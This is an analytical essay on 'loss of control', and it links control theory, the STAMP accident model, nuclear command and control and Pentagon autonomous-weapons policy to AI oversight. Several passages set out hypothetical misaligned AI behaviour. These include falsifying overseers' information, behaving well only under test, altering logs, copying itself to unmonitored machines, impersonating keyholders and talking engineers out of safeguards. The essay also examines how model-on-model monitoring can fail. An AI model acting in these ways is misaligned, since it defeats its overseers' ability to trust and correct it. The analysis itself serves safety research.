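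Wiener also worried about the purpose that people give the machine. He thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train them on real nuclear wars. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

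Researchers would now call this problem goal misspecification. Wiener's description of it is the clearest historical link between control engineering and misalignment, because he helped found the study of feedback and described the problem in its terms. It also complicates the claim that AI research developed its idea of control independently, since Wiener was a leading figure in both fields in 1960. It does not show that engineers' vocabulary later persuaded any government. Wiener was writing for scientists, and he did not use "loss of control" as a set phrase.

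Control engineers mostly did not address the question of purpose. Kalman's paper of the same year sets the desired state to zero, which is harmless because the theory is about how to reach a target that someone else has chosen.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, extended the feedback loop to whole organisations. In her model, known as STAMP, an accident happens because a structure of controllers failed to keep a process within its safety constraints, whereas traditional accident analysis looks for the part that broke. Pilots control an aircraft, managers control how pilots train, and regulators control the airlines. Each level sends instructions down and needs feedback from below. The system can fail even if every component works as its designers intended, as when the Air France stall warning stopped at very low measured airspeeds.

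Each controller acts on a process model, its beliefs about the thing it controls. An action, or the lack of one, can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not act when it needs to.
- It acts when it should not.
- It acts too early or too late.
- It acts for too long or not long enough.

The Air France crew did at least three of these. The flying pilot pulled the nose up when he should not have, did not keep it down when he needed to, and pushed it down late. His process model was wrong, since he seems to have believed at times that the aeroplane was going too fast.

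The method has reached at least one government body. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, is by someone who modelled loss-of-control risk at the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The author recalls that one of Leveson's general diagrams was the "starting seed" for some of that work. This is direct evidence that an older engineering meaning of "control" helped officials think about the AI risk. It is much weaker evidence that this meaning got them interested in the risk, because the institute had already hired people to study it. The author also finds "loss of control" intuitive but slippery and hard to communicate, which does not suggest that the phrase alone was enough to interest them.

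*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, works through the simplest case, in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. It goes through the loop part by part and asks how each could fail:

| Part of the loop | How it could fail with an AI system |
|---|---|
| Choice of action | The people are too slow, or depend on the system too much to turn it off |
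| Process model | Tests did not reveal that the AI pursues a different goal, or it behaved well only while under test |
| Sensor | The AI falsifies the information that its overseers receive |
| Actuator | The AI treats a genuine order as coming from an impostor |
| Controlled process | The AI obeys only when an order does not conflict with its own goals |

The method lets a safety engineer treat a misaligned goal as an error in the overseers' process model and deception as a fault in the feedback. The paper applies it to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chat messages for bomb threats.

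The method helps analysts find hazards but does not remove them. The paper says it does not try to solve alignment, and it leaves open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. In support of the approach, the paper notes that analysts have used Leveson's methods where a weaker intelligence directs a stronger one, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of staff. But the staff are human and work at human speed, and the paper concedes that an AI system might deceive its overseers on a quite different scale. The paper suggests that if the analysis showed no control structure could work, that would be a reason not to build the system.

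### Control by governments and teachers

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a preprint dated July 2026, argues that purely engineering definitions of control are too narrow because they require physical interventions, and a government or a schoolteacher can be "in control" without them. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the results are not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway.

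To meet this definition, a person or group needs four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, requisite variety, and subordinates or components whose goals fit together. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and pays bonuses so that the drivers who steer its lorries, and who have their own aims, will deliver parcels on time.

The objection to engineering definitions is only partly convincing. Leveson's model already includes managers and regulators, and two of the four requirements, the control loop and requisite variety, come from cybernetics. The paper's new contribution is to make choosing a goal part of control. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees has a working control loop, but it is not in control in this sense because somebody else chose the temperature.

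Under this definition, people could also lose some control without any AI system gaining any, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed the courts. They might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. The potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, according to the paper. No ministry could write an emergency plan for all of it, so a security agency would find the definition hard to use. The EU Code's wording at least identifies which system officials should look at.

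### Assumptions that AI strains

Classical control theory assumes that engineers have a model of the system, that someone has stated the target, and that the system does not model its controller. Engineers can greatly relax the need for an accurate model. *Kalman's controllability rank condition* (Sontag, 1991) surveys ways to extend Kalman's test to nonlinear systems. Robust control allows for a range of possible systems. If the growth rate in the worked example could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a cautious engineer would plan for 0.6 and count on recovery only from states below 1.67, instead of 2. Adaptive control estimates the unknown rate while the system runs, but an unstable system may leave little time for this.

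Both methods still need a bound on the model's error. Aircraft engineers can get one from wind tunnels and flight tests, but AI developers have no comparable source.

Game-theoretic control drops the assumption that the system does not act against its controller, and adds an opponent who picks the most damaging move available. If an opponent in the worked example can push with a strength of up to 0.4, in the worst case it cancels that much of the controller's strength, and the recoverable limit falls from 2 to 1.2. If the opponent is as strong as the controller, recovery is guaranteed only from the target itself. The calculation holds even if the opponent knows the controller's whole strategy.

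But this opponent can only push on x, with a strength the engineer knows. It cannot tamper with the sensor, weaken the controller or persuade the owner to want something else. The essay on Leveson's work points out that a capable AI agent could in principle "act back" on any level of the hierarchy above it, by altering logs, copying itself to places its overseers do not monitor, or influencing the people who regulate it. Wiener saw something similar in the clever Greek slave who ended up managing his Roman master. An engineer can add each known trick to the model as another permitted move, but the guarantee covers only the moves in the model.

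All of these methods also need a target. Kwatny and colleagues could define theirs as limits on speed and angle, but "do what the developers intend" cannot be expressed that way for a system that writes software, gives advice and runs errands. In Russell's proposal, the machine remains uncertain about what people want and learns it from them, so the target becomes one of the things it must estimate. Someone must still specify what counts as evidence of what people want, and a mistake there would again give the machine the wrong purpose.

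Engineers can tolerate some false readings if enough accurate sensors remain to reveal them. Guaranteeing control over a system that interferes with its own control loop likewise depends on keeping some part of the loop out of the system's reach, such as a measurement it cannot falsify or a power supply it cannot stop operators from cutting. Whether developers can build that part depends on the AI system's capabilities, which are what they know least about.

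## Positive and negative control of nuclear weapons

Governments with nuclear weapons want them to work whenever a proper order arrives, even during an attack, and never to go off otherwise. These two goals conflict, whereas control engineers usually work towards a single target. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this conflict the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons.

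In the always/never dilemma, positive control ensures that nuclear weapons can always be used when leaders order it, and negative control ensures that they are never used without authorization. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) shows how each interferes with the other. If leaders let junior commanders fire without waiting for permission, the force can respond faster, but fewer people have to agree before a weapon is launched. If leaders require several layers of approval, unwanted use becomes less likely, but an enemy who strikes first might destroy the weapons, or kill the leaders, before anyone can respond.

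The choice between positive and negative control is clearest when a crew hears nothing from its leaders. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019), a force "fails safe" if its crews cannot fire without word from the centre and "fails deadly" if they can. British missile submarines carry everything their crews need to launch, so a crew could fire even if it had lost contact with London, though it would not necessarily have the authority to do so.

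Narang argues that every nuclear state must at some point give the ability to fire its nuclear weapons to the people who would use them, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until after it has been hit by a nuclear strike. Pakistan appears to keep its weapons unassembled in peacetime. If India's army mobilised, Pakistan would probably assemble some of them early and give them to units in the field, because its communications might not survive for long. Pakistan's negative control would therefore be weakest in a crisis, when its officers were most frightened and least well informed.

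### The Strategic Air Command's "positive control"

An older use of "positive control" is nearly the opposite of Feaver's. In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft loaded and ready for immediate take-off, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *SAC Alert Operations*. Launching the bombers on a warning would save them, but the warning might be false.

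SAC's answer was to launch the bombers and have them turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Burr (2010), a historian of nuclear policy, describes this as SAC's "positive control" system, in which crews needed a positive instruction to go on. In Feaver's terms this is mostly negative control, though it also supported the "always" requirement, because bombers already in the air would survive an attack on their bases.

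The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) reported that the "go" word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft tested. In a real war, the other 5 per cent would have turned back. The memorandum also pointed out that nobody could turn back a missile launched on a false alarm, so the procedure suited only bombers.

Time magazine compared the system to the "dead man's throttle" on American trains, which stops the train if the driver dies and lets go. Unlike the throttle, however, the bombers' turning point was only a rule, not a mechanism. Burr cites Major Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. In 1963 and 1964, apparently in response to *Dr. Strangelove* and similar fiction, the Air Force made a film that emphasised how hard it would be to start a war without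 authority. It did not mention the crews' ability to act alone, and Burr found no evidence that the Air Force ever showed the film.

Both senses of "positive control" are still in use. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* applies the term to the codes and safeguards around Minuteman missiles. In the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), Peter Hayes uses it to mean the assurance that crews can always use the weapons. A former officer who asks for "positive control" of an AI system might therefore want it to be more obedient or more restrained, and it would help colleagues to ask which.

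### Locks for weapons in allied hands

By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies. American custodians were supposed to keep hold of them. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), which draws on visits to allied bases that April, reports that custodians at Air Force sites where the weapons were already on aircraft or missiles did not control access to the fenced areas. They only had to account for the weapons. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a commentary in OpEdNews, recounts that members of Congress wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of bombs on allied aircraft.

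President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until they had plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
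3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a foreign power or an organised group that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures partly achieved the first. The fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He chose the broadest of five options, one that covered both American and allied forces in NATO. That option would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

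The locks became known as permissive action links. Wiesner's memo to Kennedy describes an electro-mechanical lock for bombs and longer-range missiles that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take this device, engineers would put a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Modern versions are part of the warhead's design and allow only a limited number of tries. Narang notes that even these can only delay someone who holds the weapon, giving others time to recapture it.

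The strength of the lock's negative control depended on who knew the code. Troops in the field could not use the weapon on their own if only a distant headquarters had it. But Wiesner wrote that giving the code to the American officer beside the weapon would leave it as ready as it was before the lock was added. Kennedy could therefore buy the locks without deciding how to balance "always" against "never".

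The military was reluctant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Wiesner accepted that a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive, but thought that any channel that could carry an order to fire should also be able to carry the number. Officials changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping that it would sound less restrictive. In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority (U.S. National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

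The locks came too late for the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Kennedy wanted to be sure that American personnel at the Jupiter missile bases in Turkey would not fire without his direct authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* describes how he told Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, to have the Joint Chiefs issue new orders, and two days later asked whether Nitze had done it. Under even the smallest of Wiesner's five options, the Jupiters would not all have had locks until June 1963, so until then Kennedy could only give the order and check that his subordinates had passed it on.

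### The disputed Minuteman codes

The 1962 decision did not cover the Minuteman missiles in U.S. silos. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on them until it had a feasibility report, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). What happened next is disputed.

Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintains that until 1977 the panel that unlocked the missiles had to show eight zeros, and that all the crews knew this. But the Air Force told Congress in 2014 that crews had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

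Blair supports his claim with Air Force manuals. A 1973 revision states that the code switches will normally be at 00000000, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The 1978 checklist adds a step in which the crew inserts an unlock code. According to SAC's declassified history for 1977, this changed because SAC removed the enabling code from the launch control centres so that crews would receive it only with an order to launch.

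The documents are good evidence that, before 1977, crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. They leave some room for argument about the zeros, because the Air Force may not count a panel's normal setting as a "code", in which case its denial could be literally true. Even then, a number that every crew had would not have stopped a crew from launching without authority. According to Blair, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, former defence secretary Robert McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to learn of the setting, because he had thought the locks essential.

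According to Blair, SAC made the change to save money. It wanted to use fewer crews and have each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. The rules had required two people to watch each other around the weapons, and the remote code replaced the sleeping officer's part in that.

### Safety and control at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell. The crew's cockpit switch for arming the bomb was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the arsenal, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe.

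Nobody at Goldsboro had tried to use a bomb. Arceneaux separates accidental use, which comes from mishandling or poor design, from unauthorised use, in which the people who hold a weapon fire it without permission. Feaver's "never" covers both, but they require different safeguards. Engineers have to plan for fire, impact and stray electric currents to prevent accidents, while preventing unauthorised use means planning for a person who is trying to get round the lock and may have studied it for months.

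Failures of AI agents divide in much the same way. If an agent misreads an instruction and starts to delete a company's customer database, a prompt asking it to confirm the deletion might stop it. But an agent that is deleting records to hide what it has done will confirm. The lesson of Goldsboro therefore applies mainly to malfunctions, and much less to an agent that is trying to get around a safeguard.

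### Two keyholders

A calculation shows how the two kinds of control trade off. Suppose each keyholder has a 0.98 probability of obeying a valid order and a 0.001 probability per year of acting without one. A government could give one person the key, require two people to turn their keys together, or let either of two people launch alone.

| Arrangement | Success of a valid order | Chance of unauthorised use in a year |
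|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 98% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two keyholders, both needed | 96.04% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two keyholders, either suffices | 99.96% | About 1 in 500 |

Suppose two people each have a 0.98 chance of obeying a valid order and a 0.001 chance of acting without one, independently of each other. If both are needed, the chance that both obey is 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9604, and the chance that both act without an order is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. If either is enough, a valid order fails only when both disobey, which has probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, but either person could start a war alone.

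Requiring both keys makes unauthorised use a thousand times less likely than with one keyholder, but reduces reliability by about two percentage points. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for one weapon, and the case is stronger for a large arsenal. With a thousand pairs of keyholders, the chance of an unauthorised use in a given year is about one in a thousand if both keys are needed. If either key is enough, the government should expect about two unauthorised uses a year.

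Adding keyholders can ease the trade-off. If any two of three keyholders must agree, a valid order succeeds 99.88 per cent of the time and the chance of unauthorised use is about three in a million. Both figures are better than for a single keyholder, but the government has to find, train and protect two more people for every weapon. The government can also give someone the power to veto a launch. In the 1980s, each Minuteman launch centre monitored another centre's missiles and could block a launch that nobody had ordered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

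These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. That is a strong assumption, because a forged order might fool both of them. If a tenth of each keyholder's unauthorised acts come from a cause that affects both at once, the chance that both act without an order rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so making each keyholder individually more trustworthy would barely reduce it.

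Shared causes of failure matter on the "always" side too. If an order gets through only 95 per cent of the time, as in the Air Force's 1958 tests, the arrangement that needs both keys succeeds 91.2 per cent of the time. Even if either key suffices, the success rate cannot exceed 95 per cent, because keyholders cannot obey an order they do not receive. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recommends more redundancy and more effort to avoid such shared failures.

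The real American figures are not public, and some may not exist. US Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step. Hayes found that the command does not combine this estimate with its figures for weapon reliability, so the overall probability of positive control is unknown.

The calculation also assumes that a properly authorised order is a good one. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the keyholders check only that the order is genuine. Davis proposes that a president should need the consent of a second, independent authority, such as the defence secretary or congressional leaders, to use nuclear weapons first.

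### Human control of nuclear decisions

The United States already has policies on AI in nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the annual defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. "Positive" here means that a person must do something before a weapon can go off, which is closer to SAC's use of the word than to Feaver's.

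China joined the United States in a more limited commitment on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two commitments have different standing in 2026. A new administration can replace a posture review, but Congress's statement of policy is in a statute and has no expiry date. The Lima statement was never legally binding, and Biden left office two months after he made it. It gave neither country a way to inspect the other's systems, so each has to rely on the other's word.

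The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons, while the 2022 review also covers the actions that inform that decision. The difference matters because a person can be in the loop and still have little real control. If an AI system falsely reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, which would satisfy the Lima wording, but could be as badly misinformed as the crew of Air France 447.

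One response is to require stronger evidence that the AI is reliable. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that decision-makers in nuclear command need assurances about the worst case and provable guarantees of reliability, not just good average performance. It reports that such proofs are becoming possible for certain classes of AI problem. A proof that a system will never fail under standard operating conditions would be valuable, but it might not apply during a nuclear attack.

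These policies are weak evidence that nuclear officials' knowledge of control led them to take AI misalignment seriously. A government could adopt every one of them because it worried about hacking, faulty sensors or legal responsibility, without believing that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. The policies restrict where people may use AI, but they do not address whether anyone could shut down a misaligned system outside the nuclear chain.

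### Warheads, custodians and copies of a model

The always/never dilemma does apply to AI. A company that sells an AI agent wants it to follow legitimate instructions reliably and never to take certain actions, such as moving money, without approval. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent becomes slow and annoying to use, and customers may start approving everything without looking. The approval step then gives them little protection. In the EU Code's definition, "reliably direct" resembles positive control and "shut down" resembles negative control.

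Nobody can use a nuclear weapon without arming it, so engineers can put a lock on that one step. A general-purpose AI system has no equivalent step. It might do harm through actions that are usually harmless, such as sending an email, writing a line of code or giving advice. Developers can put locks on a few obviously dangerous actions, but a person cannot approve everything else the system does.

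A warhead does not seek its own use, and it cannot help a thief guess the code that unlocks it. A misaligned AI system in the warhead's position might look for the code, impersonate a keyholder or persuade an engineer that the lock was no longer necessary. That makes it more like a disloyal custodian than a weapon. Nuclear officials have long planned for disloyal custodians, so they may find a deceptive AI system easier to imagine than an aviation engineer would.

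Their standard remedy is a second person. AI developers might imitate this by having one copy of a model approve the actions of another, but the copies are likely to share the same hidden flaws because they have had the same training. An input that causes one to err may well do the same to the other. If the copies always behaved identically, the chance of unauthorised use in the worked example would be one in a thousand, the same as with a single keyholder. In practice they would receive somewhat different information and sometimes reach different decisions, so the chance would probably be lower.

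Models from different developers should be more independent, although they may have learned from much of the same data. A human approver differs even more from a model, but might approve too quickly or believe a false explanation. Whichever pair a company chooses, it would need to test them together and count how often both fail on the same case, because multiplying their separate failure rates does not give the risk of both failing. Even then, a misaligned model might behave well throughout the test.

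## Command and control and the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

A lock can guard the one step that arms a warhead, but most of what soldiers do has no such step, so armed forces control it mainly through orders. The American military calls this command and control, which it has defined as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission. *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, takes this wording from an older Pentagon dictionary. The definition also covers the people, equipment, communications and procedures that a commander uses to plan and direct operations.

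A commander needs the authority to give an order, a means of transmitting it, and a way to know whether anyone carried it out. Any one of these can fail while the other two still work. A colonel who has just lost his command may still have a working radio, and a broken radio doesn't take away a general's authority. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had authority over the Jupiter bases and officers to pass on his order, but two days later he had to ask whether they had passed it on.

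Transmission and knowledge correspond roughly to the inputs and measurements of control theory, but authority has no counterpart there. The equations for an airliner are the same whether a pilot or a hijacker is flying it. A soldier who realises that an impostor is giving orders over the radio, however, should ignore them.

### Subordinates with judgement

Subordinates sometimes misread their orders. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan saw from a hill that Russian troops were about to haul away captured guns, and he sent his cavalry a written order to stop them. The cavalry commander, in the valley, could not see those guns, and the Light Brigade charged a different Russian battery. More than a hundred men died.

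A subordinate may also understand an order and go beyond it. In September 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told General Douglas MacArthur that, as a matter of policy, he should use only Korean ground troops near the Chinese border. A month later he sent American troops towards the border, citing military necessity.

Outright refusal is rarer among generals, but it happened in June 1999, after Russian soldiers reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO troops did. Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted troops to block the runway. Mike Jackson, the British general there, refused and told Clark he was not going to start the Third World War for him.

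Of the controlled parties in the older cases, only subordinates have aims of their own. An airliner can malfunction, but it cannot decide that its captain's plan is unwise. The custodians of nuclear weapons can make that kind of judgment, but they are soldiers under command, so they are subordinates too.

Armed forces allow this judgement because no order can cover everything that might happen. Under what American and British doctrine calls mission command, a commander explains what he wants to achieve and leaves much of the method to his subordinates. American service members must obey lawful orders, but they are legally expected to refuse plainly criminal ones and cannot use such an order as a defence if they follow it.

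Raglan's order looks a little like goal misspecification, since its wording also fit an outcome he did not want. But his cavalry commander was trying to do what Raglan wanted and lacked the information. A misaligned AI system might understand its instructions perfectly and still pursue something else, which would make it more like MacArthur.

### Losing control to "unauthorized parties"

The Pentagon had to decide how command should work when a machine carries out the orders. In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive's first major update came in January 2023 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted the original.

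The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

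In both versions, the directive's stated purpose includes reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's list of possible causes, which includes human error, software coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks.

In the 2012 text, the Department of Defense also wanted weapons robust enough to limit a second danger, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". In this phrase, control passes from American forces to somebody else. The remedies in the next clause fit that reading, because they include anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance, roughly what people now call cybersecurity. Anti-tamper mechanisms can stop an enemy from reprogramming a drone, but they can't stop the drone's own software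 from picking the wrong target, a failure the directive deals with under unintended engagements.

Stix and colleagues found the same sense in American documents on nuclear weapons. An official who learned the phrase there might read a warning about loss of control of AI as a warning about hackers and ask for better encryption. Better encryption would make a model harder to steal, but it would do little about a model that misused access its operators had already given it, a threat that has led some analysts to describe AI as an insider risk.

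The directive would still partly cover a misaligned weapon. Its list of causes is open-ended, so it would cover an attack on the wrong target whatever the reason. But a system that lied to its operators or copied itself to another computer might never attack anything, and the directive was not written for that kind of software.

It is hard to tell how much the rules have constrained anyone. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Congressional Research Service finding from 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through this review, and a Pentagon official declined in 2023 to comment on individual systems. Nobody may have proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon may have kept the results secret. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic also points out that the directive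 binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA.

### Lost link near Washington

In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in southern Maryland. Engineers call this "lost link", and they program the aircraft with instructions to follow when it happens, such as flying back to base. The Navy said a software problem had kept the Fire Scout from following its instructions. It flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. After about half an hour the operators restored the link and flew it back to base.

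The operators kept their authority over the helicopter but lost the means to send it orders. This would resemble a loss of control under the EU Code's wording, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because the operators got the helicopter back with little effort or expense.

AI developers can learn from the incident that an agent needs a safe default for when it loses contact with the people overseeing it. Often that will be to stop and wait. The Pentagon set a similar rule in its 2012 directive: if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses communications, it must not attack targets that an authorised person has not already selected. Developers would also need to test the default, because the Fire Scout had one and it failed.

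But the Fire Scout followed its operators' commands once the radio worked again, and it had not been avoiding them. If an AI agent stops responding, its operators may not know at first whether the connection has failed or the agent is ignoring them, and restoring the connection would solve only the first problem.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Two friendly-fire incidents in the Iraq war show the opposite case, in which communications with the weapon worked but the people in charge had little real control. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, based on its flight path. The battery received no reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed.

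The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the Patriots had falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

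In the first case the crew could have held fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the machine whose output they were supposed to check. In the second, the crew received the order and carried it out exactly, but the officer did not foresee its effect. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and called for its operators to be more involved.

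The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the crew of Air France 447.

Both shootdowns were unintended engagements as the directive defines them, and neither involved an unauthorised party. They are good evidence that a human can be formally in control of a weapon but have almost no control in practice. They are weaker evidence about misalignment, because the Patriot classified targets badly but had no goal other than the one its designers gave it.

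### The directive under revision in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and no updated text seems to be public.

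One question for the revision is what counts as a weapon. The present definition covers systems that both select and attack targets, so it may exclude software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves every one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update.

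According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it. They describe future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas at present a person starts it. In the same document, the Pentagon warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

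A person who only monitors a system has to notice a problem in time to stop it, and the Patriot crews did not. The Pentagon appears not to have settled who will monitor its AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the officials had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a commander without monitoring would lack the third part of command, which is knowing whether a system did what he ordered.

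### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who decides

In 2026 the Pentagon had a public fight with Anthropic, an American company, over control of the company's Claude models, which the Pentagon was using. Nobody claimed that the models had escaped. In January the Pentagon moved to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

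On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. Courts have since disagreed about the ban. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the designation under one law unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

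On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges did not find that Anthropic had bad motives. Their decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a line quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

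Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a company that was "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions, Formosa Deportiva reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

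When Claude declines an officer's instruction because Anthropic trained it to, it is doing what its developer intended, but from the officer's point of view it has disobeyed. Misalignment is usually described as behaviour that developers or users did not intend, which leaves unclear how to classify a case where the two want different things. The EU Code has a similar gap. It refers to whether "people" can reliably direct a model but does not specify which people, which was the question in this dispute.

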